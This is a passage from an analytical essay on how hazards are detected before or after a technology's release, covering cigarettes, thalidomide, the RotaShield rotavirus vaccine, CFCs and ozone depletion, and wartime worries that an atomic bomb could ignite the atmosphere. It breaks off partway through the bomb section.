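Suppose a cautious government in 1913 had let 10,000 adults take up cigarettes and compared them with 10,000 who did not for five years before making its decision. If the volunteers were young, it would have seen almost no lung cancer in either group. Only 26 of the 649 men with lung cancer in Doll and Hill's study were under 40. If the volunteers were older men, the American rates for non-smokers imply about six deaths from lung cancer in each group over the five years, since the new smokers' risk would hardly have begun to rise. In either case, the government would have found no difference between the groups.

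Adding more volunteers to a five-year test would not have revealed the long-term risk. Even if a million young people had smoked for five years and none had developed cancer, the result would have shown only that the risk was low in those first five years, not in the thirtieth.

The pilot might still have shown that smoking is hard to give up, because that difficulty appears early, as do coughs and sore throats. In 1953 one industry insider privately called it fortunate for the companies that smoking was "a habit they can't break". A government that noticed this would have learned that it could not easily reverse a general release, even if it had no idea what might go wrong. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and by that standard addiction alone would have been a reason to go slowly and keep track of the first users for decades.

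Animal tests can shorten the wait, because a mouse's exposure takes only a year or two. Wynder's mice received cigarette tar for 71 weeks on average, and about half developed tumours. Researchers had already produced cancers in animals with tobacco extracts in the first decade of the century, and Angel Roffo in Argentina did so on rabbit skin in 1931. But critics objected that Roffo had burned the tobacco at unrealistic temperatures. Coal tar was also the more potent carcinogen on mouse skin, which was partly why Doll and Hill first suspected tarred roads. In 1931 these results could support little more than a suspicion about cigarettes.

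The German studies added evidence from people. In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller compared 86 men with lung cancer and 86 healthy men of similar age. Three of the patients and 14 of the healthy men were non-smokers. The calculation used for Doll and Hill's table gives an odds ratio of about 5.4, with a 95 per cent interval of very roughly 1.5 to 20. A larger study at Jena in 1943 also linked smoking to lung cancer. English-speaking researchers seldom cited either study until much later, and *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* attributes this partly to the war. The European Environment Agency distinguishes cases like this, where somebody had the relevant information but the decision-makers did not, from ignorance throughout society.

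By 1941, a well-informed health ministry would have had Müller's result, Roffo's rabbits, Pearl's figures on early death, the warning from Ochsner and DeBakey, and a steep unexplained rise in a fatal disease. This evidence was not proof and probably would not have justified a ban on something most men did every day, but it was enough to justify less drastic measures: an end to unsubstantiated health claims, a warning from doctors to patients, and above all a cohort study. The one that Doll and Hill started in 1951 needed only a questionnaire, a register of doctors and a record of deaths, and it produced an answer in under three years. Apart from the war, little prevented somebody from starting a similar study a decade earlier.

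The delay led to many deaths. Proctor estimates that every million cigarettes smoked cause one death about 25 years later. Americans in the early 1960s smoked about 4,400 cigarettes a year per adult, so each further year at that rate meant one eventual death for roughly every 230 adults.

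## The first rotavirus vaccine: a harm too rare for the trials

Cigarettes went on sale without any safety tests. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal brought out in the 1950s, had passed some with no apparent side effects, but its makers had not examined its effects in pregnancy. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, it was on sale in 46 countries by the late 1950s, and doctors began recommending it for morning sickness. In 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz sent questionnaires to the parents of malformed babies. About a fifth of the mothers mentioned thalidomide, but when he asked about it by name, half said they had taken it. Doctors attributed birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide to thalidomide.

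Frances Kelsey, a physician at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept the drug from being approved in the United States. She had noticed German reports of side effects and asked the manufacturer for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. But the company had already supplied doctors with 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised trials on about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. The scandal led Congress to pass a law in 1962 that made companies submit their trial plans, prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for approval before selling it. Critics objected that such rules also delay useful drugs and make them more expensive. FDA approvals fell from an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law to 15.7 a year in the following decade, but these figures do not separate useful drugs from the ineffective ones that Congress meant to stop.

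Today's staged drug trials rest on the 1962 law. In phase 1, researchers give a drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they test it in perhaps a few hundred patients for signs that it works, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. Monitoring after release is sometimes called phase 4. Thalidomide's harm was common among exposed babies, so a modest trial that included pregnant women would probably have revealed it. A harm that strikes one person in 10,000 can go undetected in all three phases, as happened with RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States.

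### Why the trials could not settle it

Rotavirus infects almost every child by the age of five and can cause severe diarrhoea and dehydration. The National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision*, prepared to help the FDA compare risks, estimates that before vaccination the virus put 55,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. Worldwide it killed about 600,000 a year. RotaShield, made by Wyeth, contained live monkey rotavirus, most of it altered to carry a gene from human strains. Infants swallowed the vaccine at two, four and six months. In trials it prevented 80 to 100 per cent of severe cases.

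The trials also found a few cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Doctors can usually push the bowel back with an enema of air or fluid, but some infants need surgery and a few die. Across 27 trials of RotaShield and related candidates, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had the condition, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo.

The rate was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but six cases are very few. Vaccinated infants made up 68.5 per cent of the total, so if the vaccine was harmless, each case had a 68.5 per cent chance of falling among them. The probability that at least five of the six would do so is

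0.685⁶ + 6 × 0.685⁵ × 0.315 ≈ 0.39.

A harmless vaccine would therefore produce a result at least this lopsided about two times in five.

Investigators later put the true excess at about 1 in 10,000, or roughly one additional case among the 10,054. Without any vaccine, about four such cases would be normal in a group of that size, and that count easily varies by two in either direction, so one extra case would not be noticeable.

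A standard formula gives the size of trial that would have been needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two rates *r*₀ and *r*₁ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*r*₀ + *r*₁) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)²

people. With rates of 4 and 5 in 10,000, *n* is about 700,000. The two groups together would have come to a third of all the babies born in the United States in a year. Counting only cases in the two weeks after the first dose, when intussusception is otherwise very rare, would cut the requirement to roughly 110,000 in each group. But the investigators would have had to know in advance that this was the period to watch.

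The trials gave some reason for suspicion, because three of the five intussusception cases began within a week of a dose. However, *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a retrospective account from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, notes that all five followed a second or third dose. Later studies found that most of the risk followed the first dose, so the trials may have pointed to the right condition partly by luck.

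The FDA licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998. It could not confirm the danger from the five cases, but the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect. The expert committee that advises CDC on vaccines asked for monitoring of that condition in particular.

### From fifteen reports to withdrawal

The monitoring relied on a national system to which manufacturers, doctors and families report illnesses that follow vaccination. By 7 July 1999 it had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Thirteen of the infants fell ill after their first dose, and 12 of the 15 fell ill within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery, including one who had 18 centimetres of bowel removed, and all 15 recovered.

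Fifteen reports did not obviously mean that anything was wrong. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so the weeks immediately after a dose added up to some 29,000 years of infant life. Before the vaccine, intussusception put 51 infants in hospital in New York for every 100,000 years of infant life. At that rate, 14 to 16 cases should have occurred in those weeks by coincidence, but only about 11 or 12 of the reported cases fell in them. Nobody knew, however, how many cases had gone unreported. A later analysis estimated that the reporting system had caught 47 per cent of cases. If so, 11 reports would represent about 23 cases, well above the number expected.

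CDC therefore looked at two places where researchers could count cases in hospital records instead of waiting for reports. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. After adjustment for age, the risk was 5.7 times normal, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.7 to 50 because only three vaccinated infants had fallen ill. Minnesota had five cases among vaccinated infants and a similar rate of 292, but neither result was conclusive by itself.

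This evidence nevertheless led CDC to recommend that doctors stop giving the vaccine until November, and Wyeth stopped distributing it. Unlike most delays, this one risked little harm, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before it began.

The larger investigation, a case-control study like Doll and Hill's, covered 19 states, where doctors had given about 80 per cent of the doses. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times normal between 3 and 14 days after the first dose (95 per cent interval 10 to 49) and about three times normal after the second. The full study, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (2001), estimated that a national programme would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants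 vaccinated.

The advisory committee withdrew its recommendation on 22 October 1999, without waiting for publication, and Wyeth took RotaShield off the market the same month. About 600,000 children had received the vaccine in nine months, according to *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021). At one case in 10,000, it had caused intussusception in about 60 of them. The harm was detected this quickly because the illness was distinctive, followed within days of a dose, and was already on a list of things to watch for. The National Academies' committee judged the chance of tracing a harm that appeared many years after vaccination to be virtually zero.

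The estimated risk of intussusception from RotaShield fell with further study. CDC's first estimates were between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 5,000. Peter and Myers (2002), in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, summarise a September 2001 workshop where an expert panel accepted that the vaccine caused intussusception but estimated the excess risk at about 1 in 10,000.

Some researchers at the National Institutes of Health thought that even the lower figure might overstate the harm. They had found hardly any rise in hospital admissions for intussusception across whole states, and suggested that the vaccine only brought forward cases that would have happened anyway. The panel considered this intriguing but unproven. Fewer than 13 per cent of infants had received the vaccine, so even the estimate from the 19-state study implies that total admissions rose by only about 4 per cent, which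 is hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

### Fifteen deaths or thirty

The National Academies' committee later reconstructed the choice using what was known in late 1999. It imagined that the FDA had to decide whether RotaShield should stay on sale, and assumed that three-quarters of infants would receive it and that it would protect 90 per cent of them. Of the 20 million American children under five, this leaves

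20 million × (1 − 0.75 × 0.9) = 6.5 million

exposed to rotavirus. The virus killed about 1.5 in a million children a year, so about 9.8 of these would die. The vaccine would meanwhile go to 3 million infants a year and cause intussusception in about 0.014 per cent of them, or 1 in 7,000, of whom 1.3 per cent would die:

3 million × 0.00014 × 0.013 ≈ 5.5.

The table gives the committee's central estimates for a year, with its ranges for the totals in brackets.

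| | Vaccine stays on sale | Vaccine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from rotavirus | 9.8 | 30 |
| Deaths from vaccine-caused intussusception | 5.5 | 0 |
| All deaths | 15 (6.5–24) | 30 (20–40) |
| Severe illness | 18,300 (5,800–44,200) | 55,000 (23,000–110,000) |
| Visits to a doctor | 162,500 (52,800–348,000) | 500,000 (365,000–672,000) |

On these figures, withdrawal doubled the number of deaths and tripled the number of severe illnesses. Deaths would have been equal only if RotaShield caused intussusception in about 1 infant in 1,900, a higher risk than even the most pessimistic of CDC's early estimates, 1 in 2,500. The committee made some rough assumptions, but one of the largest probably understated the vaccine's benefit, because it left out the protection that unvaccinated children get when fewer people around them carry the virus.

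CDC says the vaccine was withdrawn because intussusception is a serious condition and because people believed that oral rehydration, which means giving children fluids with salts and sugar, could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. If parents and doctors used this treatment well, many of the 30 deaths could be avoided without a vaccine. But the treatment was also available before 1998, and the 30 deaths still happened. Peter and Myers report that Americans used it relatively little.

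The children the vaccine saved would never be identified, whereas each child it injured had been healthy until a doctor gave the recommended dose. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so they might consider 5.5 deaths from the vaccine worse than 5.5 deaths from the virus. But keeping the vaccine on sale would prevent about 20 deaths from rotavirus, so this reason alone would justify withdrawal only if a death from the vaccine were nearly four times as bad as a death from the virus.

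Public trust probably mattered more. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), a history that draws on committee transcripts and interviews with former CDC officials and advisers, finds that concern about public confidence in vaccination as a whole significantly shaped the decision. Several unrelated controversies about vaccine safety were under way at the time. If keeping RotaShield had made parents refuse vaccines against more dangerous diseases, it could easily have led to more deaths than the 15 a year it prevented. This is a respectable argument, but the National Academies' committee did not try to estimate the effect, because that would have required guessing how far confidence would fall, how many parents would refuse other vaccines and which diseases would return. Parents could also lose trust in officials who withdraw a vaccine that does more good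 than harm.

Wyeth, which made the final decision about sales, had liability and money to consider as well.

Officials had options between keeping the vaccine for everyone and giving it up. At the 2001 workshop, the paediatrician Edgar Marcuse listed elective use and use only in high-risk groups among the possible policies. According to *Group A rotavirus gastroenteritis*, later studies linked the danger to first doses given at 90 days of age or older, when infants are naturally more prone to intussusception. An earlier first dose might also have kept most of the benefit and avoided much of the harm, but nobody had established this in 1999, and once the vaccine was gone there were no new recipients to study.

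### The cost in poor countries

Nearly all the children who died of rotavirus lived in poorer countries, as the American committee knew. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, the notice that announced the decision, stated that it might not apply where the disease was much more common. In February 2000, a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting concluded that it would be unethical to stop studying rotavirus vaccines.

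By the workshop's figure, rotavirus killed 452,000 children a year worldwide. With about 130 million births a year, that was some 3,500 deaths per million infants. If RotaShield had prevented only half of them, it would have saved about 1,700 lives per million, while causing about 100 cases of intussusception. Treatment is often hard to get in poor countries, and the highest death rate in the studies reviewed for the workshop was 54 per cent. Even at that rate, by this rough calculation, the vaccine would have saved more than 30 lives for each death it caused, compared with fewer than four in the United States.

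It made no difference in practice. Yen and colleagues report that some developing countries were reluctant to test a product that had been withdrawn in the United States, and the evaluations did not take place. A health minister who approved the vaccine would have had to explain why a product that American officials no longer recommended for American babies was good enough for local ones, and the first death would have made that much harder. Wyeth no longer had a rich market where sales could fund further development.

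Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, accept that withdrawing RotaShield was prudent in the United States but argue that the failure to test and use it elsewhere "may have cost millions of lives". They put rotavirus deaths in Africa and Asia at about 500,000 a year, or 5 million over a decade. A vaccine that reached every child from the start and prevented half of these deaths would have saved 2.5 million lives.

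That assumes the vaccine would have been half effective and reached every child. An effectiveness of half is plausible, since RotaShield's successors protected 50 to 64 per cent of children in trials in Africa and Asia, but universal coverage is not. By July 2011, five years after the first successor came into use, only 24 countries had adopted either of the two, and none was low-income. Price was a large part of the reason. RotaShield would have met the same obstacle, so "millions" looks too high. But even if it had reached only one child in ten, it would have saved about 250,000 lives over the decade.

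The withdrawal may also have had a benefit that partly offsets this loss. Glass and colleagues say it encouraged manufacturers in poorer countries to develop their own vaccines. WHO approved two Indian vaccines in 2018, nearly two decades after RotaShield left the market and too late for the children who had died in the meantime. Both now sell for less than a dollar a dose to India and to the international fund that buys vaccines for low-income countries.

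### What the successors' trials could and could not exclude

Merck's RotaTeq and GSK's Rotarix replaced RotaShield in rich countries. The FDA licensed RotaTeq in 2006 and Rotarix in 2008. It had required trials large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's, and each company enrolled more than 60,000 infants. Neither trial found an excess of intussusception.

About half of the infants in each trial received the vaccine. By the rule of three, 30,000 vaccinated infants were just about enough to rule out RotaShield's risk of one extra case in 10,000, but far too few to rule out a risk several times lower.

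They also took time, and American children had no rotavirus vaccine for about seven years. On the National Academies' central estimates, that gap led to roughly 100 deaths and 250,000 hospital admissions, although the true figures are probably lower because RotaShield would have needed some years to reach three-quarters of infants. The objection to the 1962 law applies here too, and these figures estimate the harm from delay. In return, parents and doctors got vaccines that were probably safer, and better evidence that they were.

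After release, researchers did find a smaller risk, of 1 to 6 additional cases of intussusception per 100,000 vaccinated infants, mostly after the first dose. At those rates, 30,000 vaccinated infants would have had 0.3 to 1.8 extra cases. The risk was not immediately clear in wide use either. Monitoring of American children who received RotaTeq found no increase up to February 2010. Studies found about five times the normal risk in Mexico in the week after the first dose of Rotarix, while in Brazil the risk did not rise after the first dose but doubled after the second. One suggested reason is that Brazilian infants received oral polio vaccine at the same time, which may have weakened the rotavirus vaccine's effect. In Australia, a national study estimated 5.6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants for the two vaccines together.

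This time, researchers could compare the harm with measured benefits. Yen and colleagues collected estimates for all children born in one year, followed to age five.

| | Rotavirus admissions prevented | Intussusception admissions caused | Rotavirus deaths prevented | Intussusception deaths caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 11,551 | 41 | 663 | 2 |
| Brazil | 69,572 | 55 | 640 | 3 |
| United States | 53,444 | 35–166 | 14 | 0.1–0.5 |

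These countries went on vaccinating, and by 2020 more than 100 countries had added a rotavirus vaccine to their national programmes. Yet the Australian risk of 5.6 per 100,000 is more than half the 10 per 100,000 that experts eventually settled on for RotaShield. In 1999 officials believed the risk might be 20 to 40 per 100,000, and they could weigh it only against forecasts of the benefit. According to a 2011 editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by Bhan and Green, RotaShield's benefits would probably have outweighed its risks as well.

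## Chlorofluorocarbons: harmless in every test, harmful in total

A larger trial would have revealed the harm from RotaShield, and a longer one the harm from cigarettes. Neither would have revealed the harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, because that harm depends on the total amount in the atmosphere. Somebody who buys a refrigerator is no more exposed to it than somebody on another continent who has never owned one.

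### A safer refrigerant

Most refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are poisonous, and some ran on hydrocarbons, which burn. Leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, began looking for a nontoxic, nonflammable replacement, and he and his colleagues soon settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12. Guinea pigs breathed it without apparent harm. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by inhaling a lungful and using it to blow out a candle.

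These test results were correct. CFC-12 doesn't burn, it is barely toxic at the concentrations a leak produces, and replacing the older gases surely saved lives. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioning, insulating foam and spray cans, and to clean electronics. By 1974 the world was making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12.

### How an inert gas destroys ozone

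Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops.

Most gases that people release never get that far, because they dissolve in rain, react with other chemicals or break up in sunlight. CFCs do almost none of this, for the same reason that they are safe in a kitchen. Winds mix them through the lower atmosphere within a year or two, and some of the air slowly rises into the stratosphere. High in the ozone layer, the gases meet short-wave ultraviolet light that the ozone below would have blocked. It knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule:

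CF₂Cl₂ + light → CF₂Cl + Cl

The free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO), and then loses it again to a single oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat the cycle. Sooner or later it reacts with something else, such as methane, and forms a compound that doesn't react with ozone. That compound can release the chlorine again, but eventually the chlorine drifts down and rain washes it out. By the usual estimate, one chlorine atom destroys around 100,000 ozone molecules before this happens.

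### Why no local trial could have found it

Suppose that in the 1930s a cautious government had allowed CFCs in only one city of a million people and had measured the ozone overhead for decades. Suppose also that the same use per person by 4 billion people, the world's population in 1974, would destroy a tenth of the ozone layer. The city's share of the damage would be 1/4,000 of that tenth, or 0.0025 per cent of the ozone layer. The measurements would not have revealed so small a loss, because the ozone over a given place can change by more than 10 per cent within a week.

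A comparison with another city would not have helped either, since the gas spreads over the whole planet and both cities would lose the same amount of ozone. Molina points out in *Polar Ozone Depletion (Nobel Lecture)* that the ozone hole over Antarctica comes mainly from emissions in the Northern Hemisphere. A pilot of CFCs would therefore have missed the harm until the pilot was nearly as large as worldwide use, and by then nobody could have removed the gas from the air.

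The slow removal of CFCs also hides the eventual size of the problem. If the world emits an amount *E* every year and a molecule lasts *τ* years on average, the quantity in the air after *t* years is

*Eτ*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)).

CFC-12 stays in the air for about 100 years on average. After ten years of steady emissions, the air contains only about a tenth of the CFC-12 it would eventually hold if emissions continued at that rate. If all emissions then stop, half of the gas is still there 69 years later.

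### Found by calculation

The discovery began with a measurement made for another purpose. In 1973, James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, used a very sensitive instrument of his own design to show that roughly all the CFCs ever produced were still in the lower atmosphere (Physics Today, 1995). He thought they would be useful for tracing how air moves, and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

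In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, traces his work on CFCs back to Lovelock's finding. He wanted to know what eventually happened to a gas that nothing seemed to remove. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, went through the processes that might remove CFCs from the lower atmosphere and found none that mattered. The remaining possibility was that ultraviolet light broke them down in the stratosphere. From laboratory measurements of how CFCs absorb such light, they calculated that the molecules would last 40 to 150 years and that concentrations would rise to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. They then worked out how the chlorine released from CFCs would affect ozone. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in June 1974, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs.

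Molina and Rowland could work this quickly because of an earlier scare. In 1971 several countries expected to build large fleets of supersonic airliners, and the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen was among the first to warn that the exhaust might damage the ozone layer. According to the European Space Agency's profile *Paul J. Crutzen*, the United States, France and Britain responded by setting up a joint research programme. The fleets were never built, but the research had already made ozone chemistry a serious subject.

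### What the industry disputed

Manufacturers objected that Molina and Rowland had only a calculation. Nobody had measured chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere or detected a fall in ozone, and the sea and volcanoes give off far more chlorine than factories do. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

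The argument about natural chlorine was weak, because sea salt and most volcanic chlorine dissolve in water and rain removes them long before they reach the stratosphere. The demand for measurements was fair, and researchers soon met much of it. Balloon measurements in 1975 showed that CFC concentrations fell with height about as Molina and Rowland had calculated, and in 1976 another team detected chlorine monoxide. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when cheap substitutes existed, and a few other countries did the same, but other uses of CFCs kept growing.

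The size of the danger remained uncertain. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that steady emissions would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the world's ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979 and fell to between 2 and 4 per cent by 1984, as chemists revised their figures for the speeds of the reactions. Someone following only these estimates could reasonably have concluded in 1984 that the problem was shrinking.

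### The hole that no model had predicted

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. One hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

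A NASA satellite had recorded the same losses, but its data-processing program flagged very low readings as possible errors. When NASA scientists re-examined the readings, they found a hole the size of a continent. Modellers had expected a loss of a few per cent over decades, most of it much higher in the stratosphere.

Their models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent. As *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995* explains, water and nitric acid condense into clouds in the extreme cold, below about −80°C. Elsewhere, most of the chlorine sits in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On the cloud particles these react with each other:

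HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The first sunlight of spring splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. The ordinary cycle would be slow there because the polar air contains few single oxygen atoms. But two molecules of chlorine monoxide can combine and then break up in sunlight, releasing their chlorine. The rate of this step depends on the square of the chlorine monoxide concentration, so doubling the concentration destroys ozone about four times as fast. This helps explain why ozone over Antarctica changed little for decades and then fell steeply.

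### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying from Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole to find its cause. The flights found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest, which convinced most of the remaining doubters. The negotiators had agreed to act without that result.

The first version of the treaty required rich countries to halve their production of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which was too little to stop CFCs from building up in the air. In the late 1980s the air contained about 400 parts per trillion of CFC-12, and emissions were adding about 20 more each year. CFC-12 has a lifetime of 100 years, so natural breakdown removed only about 4 a year. Halved emissions would still have added about 10 a year. Keeping the level steady would have required a cut of about 80 per cent.

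In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an expert panel reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes, and the company announced that it would end CFC production. DuPont had opposed regulation for over a decade, but it eventually acted on the kind of evidence it had asked for. It was also well placed to sell substitutes. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries had until 2010.

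Concentrations of the two main CFCs roughly doubled in the thirteen years between the warning and the treaty, and much of that gas is still in the air.

### How recovery is going

If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 international assessment, as reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by WMO, the United Nations' weather agency. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US atmospheric agency.

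The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single year reveals little about the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and quotes NASA scientist Paul Newman's estimate that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

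Some of the optimism has turned out to be misplaced. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products. Governments allowed this because experts in the 1990s estimated that only about 0.5 per cent would leak and expected such use to decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put typical leakage at 3.6 per cent and found that use had risen by 163 per cent since 2000. If this continues, they calculate, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066. (Ozone there should recover earlier than these gases decline, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone.)

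Cheating on the treaty that bans CFCs has done less damage so far. After 2012 somebody resumed making CFC-11, much of it in eastern China, and monitoring stations detected the extra emissions. Simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* showed very little effect on the hole up to that point, but a delay of about two years in its recovery if most of the gas had gone into foam that would leak later. The monitoring network still has gaps. Governments meeting in November 2026 could not agree on how to run new stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

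The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced chlorofluorocarbons contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments therefore agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026).

### Theory or luck

Molina and Rowland identified a global hazard that no trial could have revealed, eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. This is strong evidence that theory can identify such hazards. They had the mechanism right, but nobody foresaw where it would do the most damage, and by 1984 the best calculations implied that the problem was modest. The decisive evidence came from people who had kept measuring ozone at Halley, in Antarctica, since the 1950s without expecting to find a hole.

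Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, put more weight on luck. In *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) asks what would have happened if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He estimates that bromine is almost a hundred times as destructive to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom; more recent estimates put the figure at about sixty. The compounds that hold chlorine in an inactive form are fairly stable, but their bromine equivalents break down easily in sunlight, so bromine stays active even without polar clouds. Crutzen concludes that the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause or had the instruments to measure it. Nobody had considered what either element would do in the stratosphere before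 the 1970s, so the industry had not chosen chlorine for its relative safety.

Bromine is much scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so industry would probably have made less of the bromine compounds than it did of CFCs. But at sixty times the potency, 13,000 tonnes a year would have done roughly as much damage as the 800,000 tonnes of CFCs the world made in 1974. Manufacturers did sell bromine compounds called halons for fire extinguishers, and the Montreal Protocol had to control those too.

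Crutzen's argument seems right about timing. Researchers could predict the harm from theory in 1974 because, within the previous two decades, Lovelock had built his detector and the dispute over supersonic aircraft had drawn chemists to the ozone layer. The discovery did not depend on one laboratory, since ESA notes that Crutzen was already considering chlorine compounds when a draft of the paper reached him. But if the gas had acted faster, all of these people might have started too late.

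Part of this reliance on luck was avoidable, however. By the mid-1930s, chemists had shown in the laboratory that chlorine speeds up the breakdown of ozone in light. Even without knowing any ozone chemistry, Midgley could have asked, as Rowland later did, where a gas goes if nothing destroys it. The answer might have justified measuring how much was building up in the air and keeping a gas that lasts a century out of hairspray, though it would not have justified refusing CFCs in 1930, when the alternatives were killing people in their kitchens.

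## The atomic bomb and recombinant DNA: judging danger before the first trial

Molina and Rowland calculated the danger of CFCs after people had been using them for more than forty years, and there was still time to act. In 1942, and again in the early 1970s, scientists feared that the first trial of a new technology might cause the disaster. A pilot can't safely test for a danger like that, so any useful evidence has to come from theory or from experiments on something safer.

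### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller was already interested in a larger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei join (fusion). He then asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If the heat from that fusion made more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

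Oppenheimer took the train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, did some calculations. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a 1991 interview in which Bethe said he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

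The idea lingered. Before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire. The length of the flash startled James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, and he thought for a moment that the air had ignited. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan also prints, suspects that Bethe later played down how much concern remained in 1945. That October, Teller wrote to Fermi that the first test had carried more risk than later bombs would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

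### The energy balance

The fullest version of the argument is in a secret report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the 1946 report's reasoning in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. A fusion fire can spread only if each region of air it reaches gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so the three physicists estimated both rates at a range of temperatures.

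The reaction they feared most joins two nitrogen nuclei to make magnesium and helium:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

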